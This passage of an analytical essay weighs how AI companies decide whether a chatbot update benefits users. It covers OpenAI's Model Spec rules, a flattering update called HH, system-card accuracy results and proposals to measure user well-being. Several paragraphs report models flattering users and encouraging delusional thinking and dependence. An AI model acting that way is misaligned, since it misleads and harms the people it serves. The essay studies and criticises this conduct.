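OpenAI's August 2025 statement comes close to making task success its standard. The company says it cares about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", but it gives no figures for how often people do. At the end of the statement, it says staff should ask themselves whether they would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Answering that question takes the kind of judgement Model Behavior offered about HH, and the answer would help only if managers were willing to act on it.

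The Model Spec sets rules for the model's own behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the model to pursue revenue as a goal. For example, if a user with little money who mostly wants quick coding hints asks about upgrading, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. The spec also forbids any relationship that undermines the user's desire for human company. Users and developers cannot switch off either rule. The rule against sycophancy is weaker, since a user can explicitly ask for praise. That exception fits the users' column well, because people who request flattery know what they are getting.

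OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request merely from what they seem to want to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a person has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When they later ask for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check once and place the order if they confirm. This gives some weight to what people want on reflection and leaves the final choice with them.

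These rules don't determine which model OpenAI releases. A company could forbid its models to seek revenue and still release the candidate that brings back the most users. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched HH, and the company admits that its current models don't fully follow the new version either, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI made a more relevant commitment in May 2025, when it promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even if the A/B results look good. That promise covers when to overrule a good A/B result, but not how much benefit the result represents.

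Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the gap between the two approaches has widened. A reviewer can check whether a model follows a rule against flattery more easily than whether it has a virtue, but a model of good character might do better in cases the rules don't cover. Under either approach, the company still has to decide how much, if at all, extra visits count as a benefit.

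Anderson and colleagues come closest to the account described here. They want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks later, the provider would give willing users established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and ask them about regret and progress towards their goals. It would run the same tests after every major update and disclose what each mode is optimised for.

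The proposal doesn't fully cover cases like HH. People would have to choose the well-being mode, and those who most enjoy flattery seem least likely to do so. Anderson and colleagues say they don't want to replace the default, but HH was a change to the default. Their measurements would be more useful if companies also applied them to the default version.

OpenAI's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, show some of what it measures before a launch. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users get, to make replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) summarises the results. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions,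 fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7, a drop probably too large to be chance.

A less flattering chatbot isn't necessarily more truthful. The results don't show that removing the flattery caused the errors, because the update also cut the average length of the health replies by 12 per cent. OpenAI adjusted the main HealthBench score for length, but a shorter reply may still leave out a necessary warning. A test that changed length and tone separately would have shown which caused the errors.

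A reviewer couldn't complete the account from these figures. They cover accuracy and the quality of health answers, and OpenAI also classified the model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But the technology site Mixed pointed out that the release note included no comparative results on flattery. Infobae also lists no results for return visits, delayed ratings or users' success with their own tasks. Outside testers can supply some of the missing evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another recent OpenAI model, encouraged delusional thinking and dependence less.

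### Objections to keeping such an account

Companies may object that the evidence takes too long to collect. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, which left time for a month-long trial between updates. But it updated GPT-6 Luna after 22 days, so a month-long trial of the first version would still have been running when the second came out.

A company can avoid this problem by studying a kind of change instead of each release. It could spend three months studying how a more flattering tone affects people, use the result for later updates, and repeat the study whenever it changes its training method. Before each release it would then need only the quick tests of task success, accuracy on questions with known answers, and responses to a fixed set of conversations that invite flattery. It could also release an update and keep collecting evidence, as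 long as it was prepared to withdraw the update. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw HH. But a withdrawal can't undo what someone has already done on a chatbot's advice, so releasing first works better for a new chemistry feature than for a change in how the model responds to people in distress.

Another objection is that follow-up surveys are noisy and threaten privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and they want it to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a fair point, but a bad existing measure doesn't make a new one reliable. A better reason to prefer surveys is that asking more people reduces random noise, whereas collecting more data on return visits doesn't make them a measure of welfare. Voluntary surveys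 can still be biased however many people answer, because those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

Some people will find the account paternalistic, because reviewers discount things that users say they like. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the chatbot's role, see its reasons for disagreeing and overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The account forbids nothing, so a company that uses it can still offer a flattering mode to people who ask for one.

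If one company removes the flattery and its rivals don't, some users will leave, and they may end up with a chatbot that is worse for them. The company could therefore argue that keeping those users benefits them. Turley's complaint that the safer model wasn't connecting with users suggests that the risk of losing users is real, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery.

The reviewer can enter that benefit in the users' column if the company has evidence of where people go when they leave. In the four-group example, the candid version loses 2 in every 100 users by the fourth week. Suppose half of them use chatbots less and the other half move to a rival that flatters them more. Only the second half could be worse off for leaving, and the benefit of keeping them is however much better the flattering update is for them than the rival. If the two flatter people about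 equally, that benefit is close to zero. The lost revenue may still matter a great deal to the company, but it belongs in the company's column.
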